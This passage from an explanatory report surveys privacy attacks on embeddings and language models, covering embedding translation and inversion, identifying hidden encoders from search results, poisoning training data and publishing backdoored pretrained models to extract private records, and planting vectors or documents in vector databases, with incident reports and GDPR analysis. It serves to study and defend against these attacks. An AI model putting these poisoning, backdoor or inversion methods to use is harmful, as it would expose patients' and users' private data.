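| Unrelated (14 combinations) | 9–36% | 3–20% | 76–100% |

Translation made the attack worse in all six combinations of related encoders. It helped in 12 of the 14 combinations of unrelated encoders, but results were still far below the ideal case. The untranslated vectors of unrelated encoders should reveal almost nothing, so the 3 to 20 per cent success rate on them roughly indicates how often ten guesses succeed by luck.

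The paper also reports that inversion extracted information from "as many as 80% of emails". This is the best result among many combinations of encoders, and it rests on 50 emails. Forty successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 67 to 89 per cent, even before allowing for the choice of the best combination. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original, the same lenient question that Zhang and colleagues had used to test ZSinvert. In one example, inversion turned a message about an expense report awaiting approval into a fragment about an "upcoming expense statement", which reveals the topic but not the employee or the amount.

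Vec2vec also needs many vectors from the hidden encoder. With a million, the translation found the right match 92 per cent of the time. This fell to 81 per cent with 50,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. A small clinic with a few thousand notes would be a poor target for this attack, though a hospital group that splits long records into many passages could easily exceed 50,000.

Training is also unreliable. For two related encoders, 14 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, compared with only three for unrelated ones. A full run takes one to seven days, so an attacker can repeat it, but would have to recognise a good run without the true matches that the researchers used to measure accuracy.

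The tests on medical records and emails also assume that the attacker has other vectors from the unknown encoder. The researchers trained the translation on each encoder's embeddings of a million Wikipedia passages, and only then applied it to the records and emails. A thief who has only the clinic's vectors would have to train on those and guess what kind of text to embed with the known encoder, whereas the researchers drew both training sets from the same collection. The results for medical text are therefore weaker evidence about a real theft than the results for Wikipedia, where the attacker's training vectors and targets were of the same kind.

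### Identifying a hidden encoder from its search results

If the hidden encoder is a public model, an attacker who identifies it doesn't need to make a copy. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, July 2026) showed that an attacker can identify the encoder without seeing any vectors. The attacker sends a query to a search system and compares the documents it returns with those each candidate encoder retrieves for the same query. The system must search a public collection, such as Wikipedia or a set of official guidelines, so that the attacker can embed the same documents with each candidate.

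For each candidate, the attacker compares the set of documents S that the system returned with the set S′ that the candidate would have returned, using the Jaccard index:

J = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

J is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each set has three documents and they share two, J is 2/4, or 0.5. The order of the documents doesn't affect J. The right encoder should give J = 1 every time, so the attacker eliminates any candidate that gives less and continues until one is left.

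Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open encoders on 7,400 web passages and used a language model to write one question for each passage. When the system returned three documents, 17 per cent of the questions were each enough to tell all 13 encoders apart. With five documents, 61 per cent were, because longer lists are more likely to differ between encoders.

Odd queries worked even better. The researchers tried 11 strings of random letters, 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" and 11 questions about the system itself, and each query distinguished all 13 encoders. No passage is a good answer to a string of random letters, so what an encoder retrieves probably depends on peculiarities of that encoder. A test in a complete RAG application covered only three encoders. The language model usually refused to answer the random strings, but the application still displayed the documents it had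 retrieved.

A system can make the attack harder by returning only documents above a minimum similarity. At a minimum of 0.5, none of the 33 odd queries worked, and at 0.75, only eight of the generated questions worked when the system returned three documents. The effect on search quality depends on the encoder. One lost nothing at 0.75, but another, LaBSE, found 54 per cent of the relevant passages in its first thousand results without a minimum and only 15 per cent with a minimum of 0.5. Hiding the retrieved documents from users would also help, but then users could not check where an answer came from.

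The attack works only if the hidden encoder is on the attacker's list. If the owner has privately adjusted the encoder, the attacker would probably eliminate every candidate and learn only that the list is incomplete. The attack also fails on a private collection, because the attacker has no copies of the documents to embed. The clinic's notes are private, but the clinic might use the same encoder for a public page that searches health leaflets. An attacker could identify the encoder there, then use it to attack stolen vectors of the notes.

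Knowing the encoder makes the other attacks in this family much easier. If its parameters are public, the attacker can download it, create any number of text-embedding pairs and check every guess without a vendor monitoring the activity. In their survey of earlier attacks, Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but its formula also needs the corresponding texts, because the attacker has to embed them with the public encoder to get A. An attacker who has only vectors but has identified an open encoder can create those pairs from any text.

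### Stealing a language model's embedding layer

Stealing a language model's "embedding projection layer" is a different kind of attack, despite the similar name. According to Tamber and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that carefully chosen queries could extract this layer from a model behind an API, and they also determined the size of the hidden states in some of OpenAI's models.

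This layer consists of the vectors wᵢ that a language model uses to calculate its next-token probabilities. The scores for tens of thousands of tokens depend on a hidden state with only a few thousand entries. An attacker who collects enough lists of scores can therefore find the number of entries in the hidden state by counting how many of the lists are linearly independent.

The vectors are part of the model and are the same for every user. Extracting them exposes some of the company's parameters, but nothing that Anna or her doctor has written. Tamber and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the attack. Knowing the vectors could in principle help an attacker recover somebody else's prompt from its output probabilities, but the attacker would still have to obtain those probabilities.

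### Why remedies for copying do not stop inversion

Copying the clinic's encoder takes away the vendor's exclusive control of a product, while inverting the clinic's vectors takes away Anna's control of her medical history. The vendor can monitor its API and change its terms, but it usually can't see the clinic's database. The clinic can protect that database but has no way to stop strangers from buying text-vector pairs through the API. A vendor that works to prevent copying is protecting its own asset, and this helps its customers' patients only to the extent that inversion depends on the API.

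Query limits make it harder to collect millions of pairs and slow down vec2text and Zero2Text, which query the encoder for every text. But ALGEN, the surrogate attack and vec2vec send no queries once the attacker has the leaked data. If the clinic uses an open encoder, the attacker can run it privately and no limit applies.

Suspicious queries are hard to detect even when copying is the only concern. *StolenEncoder* (2022) explains that an encoder is meant to serve many different tasks, which makes it hard to define an abnormal query, and that an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) instead estimates how much of the embedding space each user has covered and penalises those who cover too much. Ordinary customers embed one kind of text or image, so their vectors fill a small part of the space, while someone copying the whole encoder needs vectors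 from all over it.

This could catch someone copying a general-purpose encoder, but it would probably miss many inversion attacks. An attacker who wants medical notes gets the best training data by embedding medical text, so their queries look like a clinic's. Zero2Text's queries are even more concentrated, because their embeddings move toward one target vector.

Watermarks help a vendor prove that a copy is stolen. Dziedzic and colleagues propose training the encoder on secret extra tasks, whose effects a copy would inherit. Other designs mix a secret vector into the embeddings of texts that contain certain trigger words, so that a model trained on those embeddings reproduces the mark. The vendor can then test a suspicious product for the watermark and go to court. Inversion leaves no product to test, because the attacker only recovers text such as Anna's note, and a watermark in the embedding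 would not make the note less readable.

A watermark that changes the vectors may not protect them from inversion. None of the defences Chen and colleagues tested was effective, including a watermark that applies a secret linear transformation to every embedding. The formula for their map suggests why the watermark would fail. If the provider multiplies every vector by an invertible matrix M, the leaked pairs contain the transformed vectors too, so least squares finds M⁻¹W instead of W, even if the attacker doesn't know the watermark exists.

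Some precautions make both attacks harder. Tamber and colleagues advise vendors to build encoders on a base model that outsiders cannot guess and to avoid publishing details such as the tokenizer. They also warn that published embeddings of public texts give a copier free training data. Withholding those embeddings would also deprive an inversion attacker of ready-made pairs of texts and embeddings, and hiding the base model would leave the attacker without a closely related model to start from. These precautions cannot make an encoder safe from inversion, because anyone who can buy access to it can still create pairs.

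## How poisoning increases what can be inferred

An attacker can make private facts easier to infer by tampering with a model before anyone uses it. The attacker adds records to the training data, or alters a pretrained model that someone else will train further, and later infers a private fact by sending ordinary queries to the finished model. Poisoning and inference, which taxonomies usually list as separate attacks, are two stages of this attack. The poisoned records make the model's later answers depend more strongly on the private fact, which the attacker doesn't yet know when inserting them.

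### Making one record matter more

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, asked whether someone who can add data to a training set can use that ability to learn about other people's entries in it. An attacker who wants to find out whether the clinic trained its readmission model on Anna's record needs the model to behave as differently as possible depending on whether it did. Adding many copies of the record would be counterproductive, because the model would then memorise the record and recognise it whether or not the clinic's own data included it.

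For example, a simple classifier might predict the majority label of the three most similar training records. Suppose Anna's true label is "readmitted". The attacker adds one copy of her record with that label, one copy labelled "not readmitted", and a near-copy also labelled "not readmitted". If the clinic's data include Anna, the three closest records are her own and the two exact copies, so the classifier predicts "readmitted". If not, the three closest are the attacker's, and it predicts "not readmitted". The attacker can therefore tell from a single query whether she was in the data.

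The result is less clear-cut for neural networks, so Tramèr and colleagues added several copies of a target image to the training data, all with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, and a correctly labelled original becomes an exception with an unusually large effect on the prediction. For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence in the right label was at least 99.98 per cent without poisoning, whether or not the picture was in the training data. With 16 mislabelled copies, it was between 0.4 and 28.5 per cent if the picture was in the training data and at most 2.4 per cent if it wasn't.

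The table shows how much poisoning helped with three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Poisoned records per target | Measure | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on images | 8 (0.03% of the training set) | Members found when 0.1% of non-members are wrongly flagged | 7% | 59% |
| Attribute inference on census data | 16 (0.07%) | Women found when 0.1% of men are wrongly flagged | 1% | 30% |
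| Extracting a six-digit number from a language model | 64 (0.3%) | Median number of guesses needed | 9,018 | 230 |

The percentages in the second column are for one target. The researchers attacked 250 images at once, so the poisoned copies equalled about 8 per cent of the original training set. They got similar results when they attacked 50 images.

For attribute inference, the attacker adds mislabelled copies of both possible versions of a record, such as Anna with diabetes and Anna without. These make the model less accurate on both versions, but her real record partly offsets the effect on the true one. Without poisoning, the attack on census data did worse than imputation, but with four or more poisoned records per target it beat imputation. The gain depends on the person's own record being in the training data, so it is record leakage, which had been hard to demonstrate without poisoning.

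Poisoning also exposes people who would otherwise be fairly safe. Among the 5 per cent of images that were hardest to attack, adding four mislabelled copies of each raised the share of members found from 0.1 to 43 per cent.

To extract the six-digit number, the attacker added the text that precedes it, followed by zeros. The figure of 230 guesses also assumes the attacker could choose the preceding text, for example by getting the victim to write the number after a piece of source code. When the attacker could not choose it, poisoning reduced the guesswork by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 39.

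### Inferring a statistic about everyone

Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, had already used poisoning to learn about a dataset as a whole. Suppose several clinics pool their records to train a model that predicts readmission, and one clinic wants to know whether 30 or 70 per cent of the others' patients have a history of opioid addiction. It contributes a tenth of the records, all describing patients with such a history and all labelled "readmitted". In reality, 40 per cent of such patients are readmitted.

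If p is the poisoned share of the data, t is the share of genuine records with the property, and r is the true readmission rate among them, the rate that the model sees is

(p + t(1 − p)r) / (p + t(1 − p))

When t is 30 per cent, every 1,000 records include 270 genuine and 100 poisoned records of addiction. Of these 370 records, 208 (56 per cent) have the label "readmitted". When t is 70 per cent, 352 of 730 (48 per cent) have it. An accurate model therefore predicts readmission for these patients when t is 30 per cent but not when it is 70 per cent, so the attacker can tell which value is correct from the model's prediction.

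Chase and colleagues tested the attack on census data and on a spam filter trained on Enron emails. With 9 to 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the attacker could use the predicted labels alone to tell two preset fractions apart more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The attack also worked on a feature that the researchers had assigned at random. An earlier attack that used the model's parameters but no poisoning was barely better than guessing on that feature, so poisoning can create a leak as well as enlarge an existing one.

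### Corrupted pretrained models

Developers often download a pretrained model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data. An attacker who publishes a corrupted model can therefore affect the privacy of that data without adding any records to it.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, built models that store some of the fine-tuning records in their own parameters. The corrupted model contains units that compute h = max(0, w · x + b), where x is the input, and the attacker sets w and b so that very few inputs activate each unit. When a record does, training changes the parameters in proportion to the gradients of the loss L:

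∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) x and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂h

Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives the record x. For example, if w changes by (−2, −5) and b by −10, the record was (0.2, 0.5). The same update is usually large enough to switch the unit off for the rest of training, so later records don't overwrite the stored one.

An attacker who obtained the fine-tuned parameters could recover recognisable images from a vision model and nearly perfect sentences from BERT. The hidden units can make training break down, and these results come from runs where it didn't. An attacker limited to queries could use model extraction to recover the altered weights, then read the record from them. Feng and Tramèr did this with under 10,000 queries, but only on a simple network and with an attacker who could submit any numbers as input.

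Another paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs only queries but aims for membership inference. The attacker has a list of candidate records and trains a language model to memorise them before publishing the model. Fine-tuning on the victim's data then reinforces the candidates that are in that data, while the model partly forgets the others.

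In a test on clinical notes, the researchers inserted invented records linking fictitious patients to rare diseases. With false alarms allowed on 1 per cent of non-members, poisoning raised the share of members found from 2 to 93 per cent. In another test, on personal details such as names and addresses, the share rose from 5 to 87 per cent for targeted records and to 66 per cent for untargeted ones. (The paper prints this last figure as 0.664%, but the figures beside it show that it is a fraction.) Each of these records appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes memorisation easier.

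The attack's success depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. It found 33 per cent of the targeted members with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, and 5 per cent with a version of LoRA that also compresses the model to four bits. The largest language model tested had 2.7 billion parameters, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody has verified that the attack transfers to larger ones.

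### Poisoning language models in 2026

Newer attacks work on larger models and need less control over training. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, assume an attacker who knows the wording of a record, such as "SSN number for Alice is", but not the number. For each secret, the attacker adds about 100 records to the training data with the same wording and random numbers. Each begins with a few tokens chosen so that ordinary training makes the wrong numbers less likely. Training on the victim's own record makes the true number more likely, so the model gives it a much higher probability than neighbouring numbers.

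Al Mamun and colleagues planted 100 invented secrets in the training data. After poisoning, three Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters each assigned at least 98 of the secrets a probability above 50 per cent, so an attacker could expect to see a given secret within a couple of tries. Without poisoning, none of the secrets passed that threshold. In a test on GPT-2, 50 poisoned records had little effect, while 500 or more weakened the attack. To choose the extra tokens, the attacker needs a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's.

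*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing anything about a particular record. Some companies fine-tune models on conversations contributed by the public. The attacker contributes ordinary mathematics questions with answers, plus conversations in which someone asks for a question on a topic and receives one of the attacker's questions. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including questions contributed by other people.

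In the attacker's best case, adding 50 poisoned examples to 5,040 genuine ones let it extract 8.8 per cent of other contributors' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4 per cent. On other models, 100 poisoned examples sometimes made little difference, in one case raising the share from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent. A question counted as extracted if it appeared anywhere among roughly 40,000 outputs, so these rates do not measure whether the attacker could tell which outputs were genuine. The test questions were also about mathematics and coding, not private matters.

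### What differential privacy still guarantees

Both of the datasets that differential privacy compares can contain the attacker's records, so the guarantee for everyone else's records survives poisoning, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. For membership inference, it limits the share of members found (TPR) at a given rate of false alarms (FPR) to

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If δ is ignored and ε is 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members can find at most 0.27 per cent of members, however many records the attacker adds. The 59 per cent found in the image test would be impossible with an ε below about 6.4. At ε = 8, the formula behind these figures no longer gives a useful limit.

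Developers often accept such high values because they expect real attacks to fall far short of the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe if the pretrained model comes from an untrusted source. When the pretrained model was corrupted, an attacker who saw only the finished model's outputs came close to the maximum.

Al Mamun and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that their attack can bypass differential privacy. They tested it on one secret number in a GPT-2 model. The attacker could also change how the model was trained, and ranked possible numbers by how sharply the model's loss rose around each one. At ε = 10, the true number was in the top 100 but not the top 50. It ranked first only when training used so little noise that ε was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to bypass. They do have a practical point, because the model was much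 worse at predicting text at ε = 10.

The guarantee covers single records, so it weakens if the training data contain several records about Anna. It also does not stop the attack by Chase and colleagues, because the share of patients with some property hardly depends on any one record.

### Planting documents in a vector database

An attacker can invert a stored embedding without poisoning a training set. But knowledge about the encoder can help an attacker poison the database itself by writing documents that will rank highly in searches.

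An attacker who knows the encoder can keep changing a text's wording until its embedding is close enough to that of a chosen question for the search to return the text. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) reports that single documents made this way reached the top results for 92 per cent of the targeted questions, although the text was not fluent. In an index of 100,000 documents, a coordinated group of entries took an average of 9.9 of the top ten places. Fluent documents that repeated the question's wording and added a false claim worked equally well, so an attacker who can predict the question may not need to know the encoder.

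Knowing the encoder matters more when the attacker can't predict the question. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) found that passages written for one encoder work mainly on other encoders in the same family, so an attacker has reason to identify a hidden encoder before writing the passages.

An attacker can also write such documents with an inversion model, by choosing a vector close to the questions that users are likely to ask and using vec2text to generate a text for it. The attacker needs an inverter trained for the encoder and the ability to query the encoder, but not the encoder's parameters. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites a study of this use, *Does Vec2Text Pose a New Corpus Poisoning Threat?* One difficulty is that the best vector for attracting many questions, such as their average, may not be the embedding of any real text.

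The black-hole attack avoids this difficulty by inserting vectors directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, observed that the region around the centre of a set of embeddings is nearly empty, yet the centre is relatively close to every vector. If m is the average squared distance from a vector to the centre, the average squared distance between two independently drawn vectors is 2m. With hundreds of dimensions, most distances are close to the average, so a vector planted at the centre can be nearer to a question than any genuine document. Real collections cover many topics, so the attack divides the vectors into thousands of clusters and plants vectors at the centre of each.

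When the planted vectors equalled about 1 per cent of the database, they took 65 to 81 per cent of the top ten places on one dataset and 30 to 58 per cent on another, depending on the encoder and the type of index. The attacker needs no inversion model and no knowledge of users' questions, but has to get information about the embeddings in one of these ways:

- **Exporting the database.** Even a tenth of the vectors gave more than half the effect of a full export.
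- **Embedding public questions with the same encoder.** This worked well on 10 of 14 datasets. It failed where questions and documents had similar embeddings.
- **Altering a public dataset that comes with embeddings.** The attacker plants the vectors and waits for others to download them. They took 71 to 76 per cent of the top ten places.

The attacker could not choose the vectors if the system accepted only text and computed its own embeddings. The attack also reveals nothing private by itself, but it could become the first stage of a privacy attack if the planted entry contained an instruction for the language model to repeat the other retrieved documents.

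### What the attacker must insert and know

| Attack | What the attacker inserts | What the attacker must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | 8 to 64 records per target | The target's record, or the text before the secret |
| Chase and colleagues | About 10% of the training data | The property, examples with and without it, and the training method |
| Feng and Tramèr | A whole pretrained model | Roughly what the private data look like |
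| Wen and colleagues | A whole pretrained model | Candidate records |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | About 100 records per secret | The wording around the secret and the model's architecture |
| Furukawa and Oprea | 50 to 100 examples beside 5,040 | The subject area |
| Li and colleagues | About 1% of the stored vectors | Some embeddings, or the encoder |

The attacks that reveal most about a chosen person generally require the attacker to know a lot about that person already. To infer Anna's diabetes, the attacker needs the rest of her record and a way to add to the clinic's training data. A partner hospital or an insider might have both, but a stranger probably would not. But the attacker's knowledge needn't be exact. When Tramèr and colleagues gave the attacker only an image similar to the target, the share of members found fell by a factor of less than 1.6. Poisoning helped with the six-digit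 number as long as the attacker knew the last eight tokens before it.

A stranger is more likely to be able to contribute conversations to a public project or upload a model. Wen and colleagues point out that developers often check their fine-tuning data and would probably notice mislabelled records, but rarely have a way to inspect a model's parameters. Checking the data may also miss poisoned examples that look like ordinary questions and answers. Furukawa and Oprea tried four kinds of filter on their examples of this type, and the most accurate caught 39 per cent of them.

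## Which attackers and deployments make the attacks matter

An attack demonstrated in a paper matters in practice only if a real attacker can get what the attack requires and has no quicker way to learn the same information. The table applies this test to five attackers.

| Attacker | What they see | Is the encoder or model known? | Attack that fits | Easier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a copied vector database | Stored vectors, usually with text | Often | Embedding inversion, attribute inference | Read the text |
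| Company hosting the vectors | Stored vectors, vectors of new queries, often text | Usually | Embedding inversion, attribute inference | Read the text, if the customer keeps it there |
| Participant in distributed inference | Hidden states, one per token | Yes | Token-by-token reconstruction | None for a participant in the middle |
| User of a RAG service | Answers, sometimes the retrieved documents | Sometimes | Membership and context inference | Ask for the documents |
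| Anyone with public text and a language model | Posts and photographs | No encoder involved | Attribute inference | Look for an outright statement |

### The text beside the vector

A thief who copies a vector database usually doesn't need to invert the embeddings, because the database also contains the text. The clinic's language model uses the text of the notes, which is simplest to store next to the vectors. The cloud-security company Orca Security points out that these databases hold full passages alongside the embeddings, often with names and email addresses in separate fields. A thief with such a copy can read Anna's note directly, whereas Vec2text could at best reconstruct the same note.

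Given this objection, the reconstruction results imply much less danger than they seem to for the most common kind of RAG system. The objection fails where the vectors are stored apart from the text. The clinic might keep the notes in its hospital records system and store only a note number with each vector, so a thief would get only vectors and meaningless numbers. Elaasar and Lopes mention organisations that keep only embeddings to comply with data-minimisation policies, which require them to hold no more personal data than they need. They also list places where a vector appears without its text, such as a memory cache or a message between two parts of an application.

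A thief who has stolen the vectors needs to know which encoder produced them. The application's settings often name it, and the length of the vectors is another clue. According to Elaasar and Lopes, GTR produces 768 numbers, mistral-embed 1,024 and text-embedding-3-large 3,072. A length of 1,536 leaves at least two candidates, since ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small share it. The thief could then try an inverter for each candidate and check which one's reconstructions, when embedded again, are close to the stolen vectors.

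Discarding the original text and keeping only its embeddings gives attackers a reason to invert them, since they can no longer read the text directly. This is still a sensible precaution because attackers recover less through inversion than they would by reading the text, but it would be a mistake to treat the remaining embeddings as harmless.

### What exposed databases have contained

Security companies have been finding open vector databases since at least 2024. Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* describes about 30 servers holding corporate or private data that anyone could read. The data included private company emails, customers' personal details, financial records and job applicants' résumés. One database held patients' information for a medical chatbot, and a visitor could have altered it as well as read it.

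OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024), an entry in an incident monitor, dates these findings to August 2024 and reports hundreds of leaking language-model servers and vector databases. Most were installations of Flowise, a tool for building language-model applications, rather than vector databases. Legit Security found 438 vulnerable Flowise installations, and most of the owners it contacted closed off access.

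Unlike the other accounts, UpGuard (2025) reports what share of the databases it found returned data to an anonymous visitor. In April 2025 its researchers found 1,170 installations of Chroma, an open-source vector database, that were reachable from the internet, and 406 of them returned data. Most of the 406 held little of interest, because developers had only been trying out the software. A few supplied data to real chatbots. One of these held an online business's customer-support conversations. According to Chroma's documentation, authentication was off by default.

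UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) describes the most serious leak from that survey. My Jedai, a very small Russian company that lets customers build chatbots, had left open a Chroma database with 341 collections of documents. One collection held designers' responses to a questionnaire about a programme run by Canva, an Australian design-software company. It included 571 different email addresses and detailed comments on pay and working experience. The researchers found this collection by searching the text for "gmail.com". My Jedai secured the database the day after they reported it, but nobody explained how the responses had got there.

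LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports an open database running Qdrant, another popular product, that held over a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining. In an undated investigation, Orca Security reports finding diagnoses, health-insurance details and facial recognition records linked to employees' profiles. One database contained support tickets in which customers had typed their passwords, and the researchers used those passwords to log in to accounts on another company's platform.

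These companies sell protection against the problem they describe and naturally report the worst of what they find. Their accounts show that such leaks happen, but UpGuard's survey suggests that a typical open database contains little worth stealing.

Attackers can get in through software flaws as well as missing passwords. ThaiCERT's notice *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (May 2026) warns of a flaw that could let an attacker run any program on an exposed Chroma server without logging in.

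The most recent incident was a breach at a host rather than the result of a customer's carelessness. Intruders used stolen credentials to gain administrative access to part of Qdrant's cloud service in late November 2026, according to *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (Antipov, 2026), a report in the Russian trade press. They then obtained more credentials for the systems that run customers' databases. Qdrant noticed on 3 December. It told customers that it could not rule out a compromise of their data, though investigators had not established that anyone had copied data from customers' databases. The intruders could also read the directory of account holders, and because the service did not log such reads, Qdrant cannot rule out that they copied names and email addresses.

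This account is based on one news report. Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026), a notice on the company's status page, announces urgent work on one region's servers on 6 December and does not mention an intrusion. If the report is right, the intrusion matters more than an open test server, because one break-in at a host can expose many customers who configured everything correctly.

### Inversion outside the laboratory

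The researchers in these accounts read text rather than inverting embeddings, and criminals could have done the same if they reached the servers first. There appears to be no public, confirmed case of a real attacker inverting embeddings.

The grades in MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue are consistent with this. MITRE gives model inversion its lowest grade, "Feasible". It gives stealing information by ordinary hacking its highest, "Realized", which means that an attacker has used the technique in a real incident. Embedding inversion has no grade because the catalogue's entry on inversion doesn't cover it.

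The lack of cases is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Someone who has copied the clinic's vectors can invert them on a private computer without leaving a trace in the clinic's logs. If the attacker needs a commercial encoder, the vendor sees only a customer paying to embed text. A victim might never find out how a fact leaked. Attackers have also had little reason so far to learn a harder method, because they have had plenty of readable databases to target.

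OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. The entry covers unauthorised access, leaks between customers who share a database, embedding inversion, poisoned documents, and unwanted changes in a model's behaviour after retrieval is added. Its three example scenarios are a job application with hidden instructions, a shared database that returns one group's documents to another, and a chatbot that becomes less empathetic. These mainly illustrate failures of access control and document checking, and none involves inversion.

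### Companies that hold or receive only vectors

A company that hosts a vector database can see the same stored vectors as a thief who copies the database, but its access is ongoing. It also receives a vector for every new search, so even if a clinic keeps its notes elsewhere, the host can still learn from the query vectors what the clinic's doctors are asking about. The host often knows which encoder produced the vectors, either because it offers embedding as part of the service or because the customer named the encoder in the configuration. A host that computes the embeddings itself receives the original text, so it doesn't need to reconstruct it.

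Inversion becomes the main risk when a system sends vectors instead of text so that the recipient won't see the words. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for private search of a user's own files. Documents and queries stay on the user's laptop by default. If the answer isn't there, the laptop embeds the query and, with the user's consent, sends only the resulting 384 numbers to an outside index.

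A test on 285 sensitive legal and clinical queries, containing 708 names and other entities, compared sending only the embedding with masking the entities in the text. Masking still exposed 86 per cent of the words and 61 per cent of the entities, and made search results 24 per cent worse. Sending only the embedding exposed no words and, by the test's measure, no entities, and kept 99.9 per cent of the search quality.

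The first zero follows from the design, because the laptop sends no words. The paper describes no inversion attack, so the second zero doesn't show whether a determined recipient could recover the entities.

Zerhoudi and colleagues call their method a "practical privacy improvement" without a formal guarantee. They acknowledge that inversion can partly reconstruct queries, and they leave the size of the risk as an open problem, noting that the attacker may or may not know the encoder. In their design, however, the company running the index almost certainly knows it, because a query vector is useful only if the documents in the index were embedded with the same encoder or one that produces compatible vectors. The encoder in their search experiments is a small open model that anyone can download, which makes inversion even easier.

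Queries also tend to be short, and vec2text has done best on short texts. The company may not need vec2text, because finding the documents nearest to a query takes the same calculation an attacker uses to match a vector to the nearest label. If the ten closest documents are all about insulin pumps, the company knows roughly what the user asked.

Sending only a query's embedding can fairly be called an improvement over sending plain text to a company that stores every query and might later have its records stolen, because the thief would have to do some work to read them. It gives little protection against a company that wants to know what its users are searching for.

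### Participants in distributed inference

A participant who runs some layers of a shared language model must have the parameters for those layers, and can download the rest if the model is open. The attacks on hidden states need little more than these parameters, and they recover short prompts almost perfectly.

A participant in the middle of the chain has no access to a stored copy of the prompt, so the objection about readable text does not apply. A participant at the start can recover the prompt more easily if it receives the initial vector for each token, because it can look up each vector in the model's published embedding table.

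Reconstruction works best in this setting, and attackers have the fewest other ways to get the text, but comparatively few people are affected. Someone who types a medical question into an ordinary commercial chatbot sends the text to the company that runs it, so the company has no need to reconstruct it. Hidden states become the weak point only when a user has chosen shared computing, or a privacy scheme built on it, believing that the other machines cannot read the prompt.

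### Users of a RAG service

An ordinary user of the clinic's assistant sees answers and perhaps the documents behind them, but no vectors, and so cannot perform embedding inversion. The user can test whether a particular document is in the store, look for traces of hidden context in the answers, or ask the assistant to repeat what it has retrieved. Asking the assistant directly takes the least skill and, if it works, returns exact wording.

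A user may also be able to identify the encoder from the documents the system returns. Raelijohn and colleagues argue that this makes services built on public documents more vulnerable to inversion than people assume. Users' questions to these services can be private even though the documents are public. For example, a patient may describe symptoms to a service that searches medical journals, and a pupil may mention a relative's illness to a homework assistant.

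To recover other people's questions, a user who has identified the encoder must also obtain their query vectors, for example from an unprotected log or cache. An operator who deletes the text of old queries but keeps their embeddings for analysis would create this risk.

### Anyone with public text and a language model

The remaining attacker uses a commercial chatbot or a free model to analyze what people have posted, without breaking into any system. An ordinary search is enough when the target has stated the fact outright, but no easier method works as well as the model if the target has only left clues.

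Attribute inference from text is the most widely available of these attacks, and its victims have the least help. A clinic can set a password on its database, but nobody administers the posts of a person who has mentioned a low-sugar breakfast on one site and a home town on another. The low cost per person matters most to attackers who want to profile thousands of people, such as fraudsters choosing whom to approach or an employer screening every applicant.

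### Whether an embedding is personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that a party is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. Whether an embedding counts as personal data therefore depends partly on how well inversion attacks work.

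The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this test in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code replacing each author's name, and only the Board could link the codes to people. The Court held that a person's opinions necessarily relate to that person, but that coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case. Whether they are personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte depends on whether it could reasonably identify the authors. The Board, which could identify them, still had to tell people at the time of collection who would receive their comments.

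The case did not concern embeddings, but its reasoning applies to them. Anna's vector is personal data for the clinic because the clinic can match it to her record. For a host that receives vectors and note numbers, the answer depends on whether it could use the numbers to identify a person. If the clinic used an encoder that anyone can query, and the notes are short and contain names, it would be hard to argue that the host has no means of doing so. If the notes are long and the clinic trained the encoder privately, the host's argument is stronger. A reconstruction without a name could also be enough to identify someone if it mentions a rare disease and a small town.

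The same question arises after a theft, because the GDPR requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A clinic that lost only vectors might claim this exception, but it would then have to explain why a thief could not invert them.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The Board expects developers to consider attacks such as attribute inference, membership inference and model inversion. The opinion covers people in the training data, so it doesn't settle whether an embedding of text processed after training is anonymous. But regulators will probably ask a company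 that calls its stored vectors anonymous for the same kind of testing.

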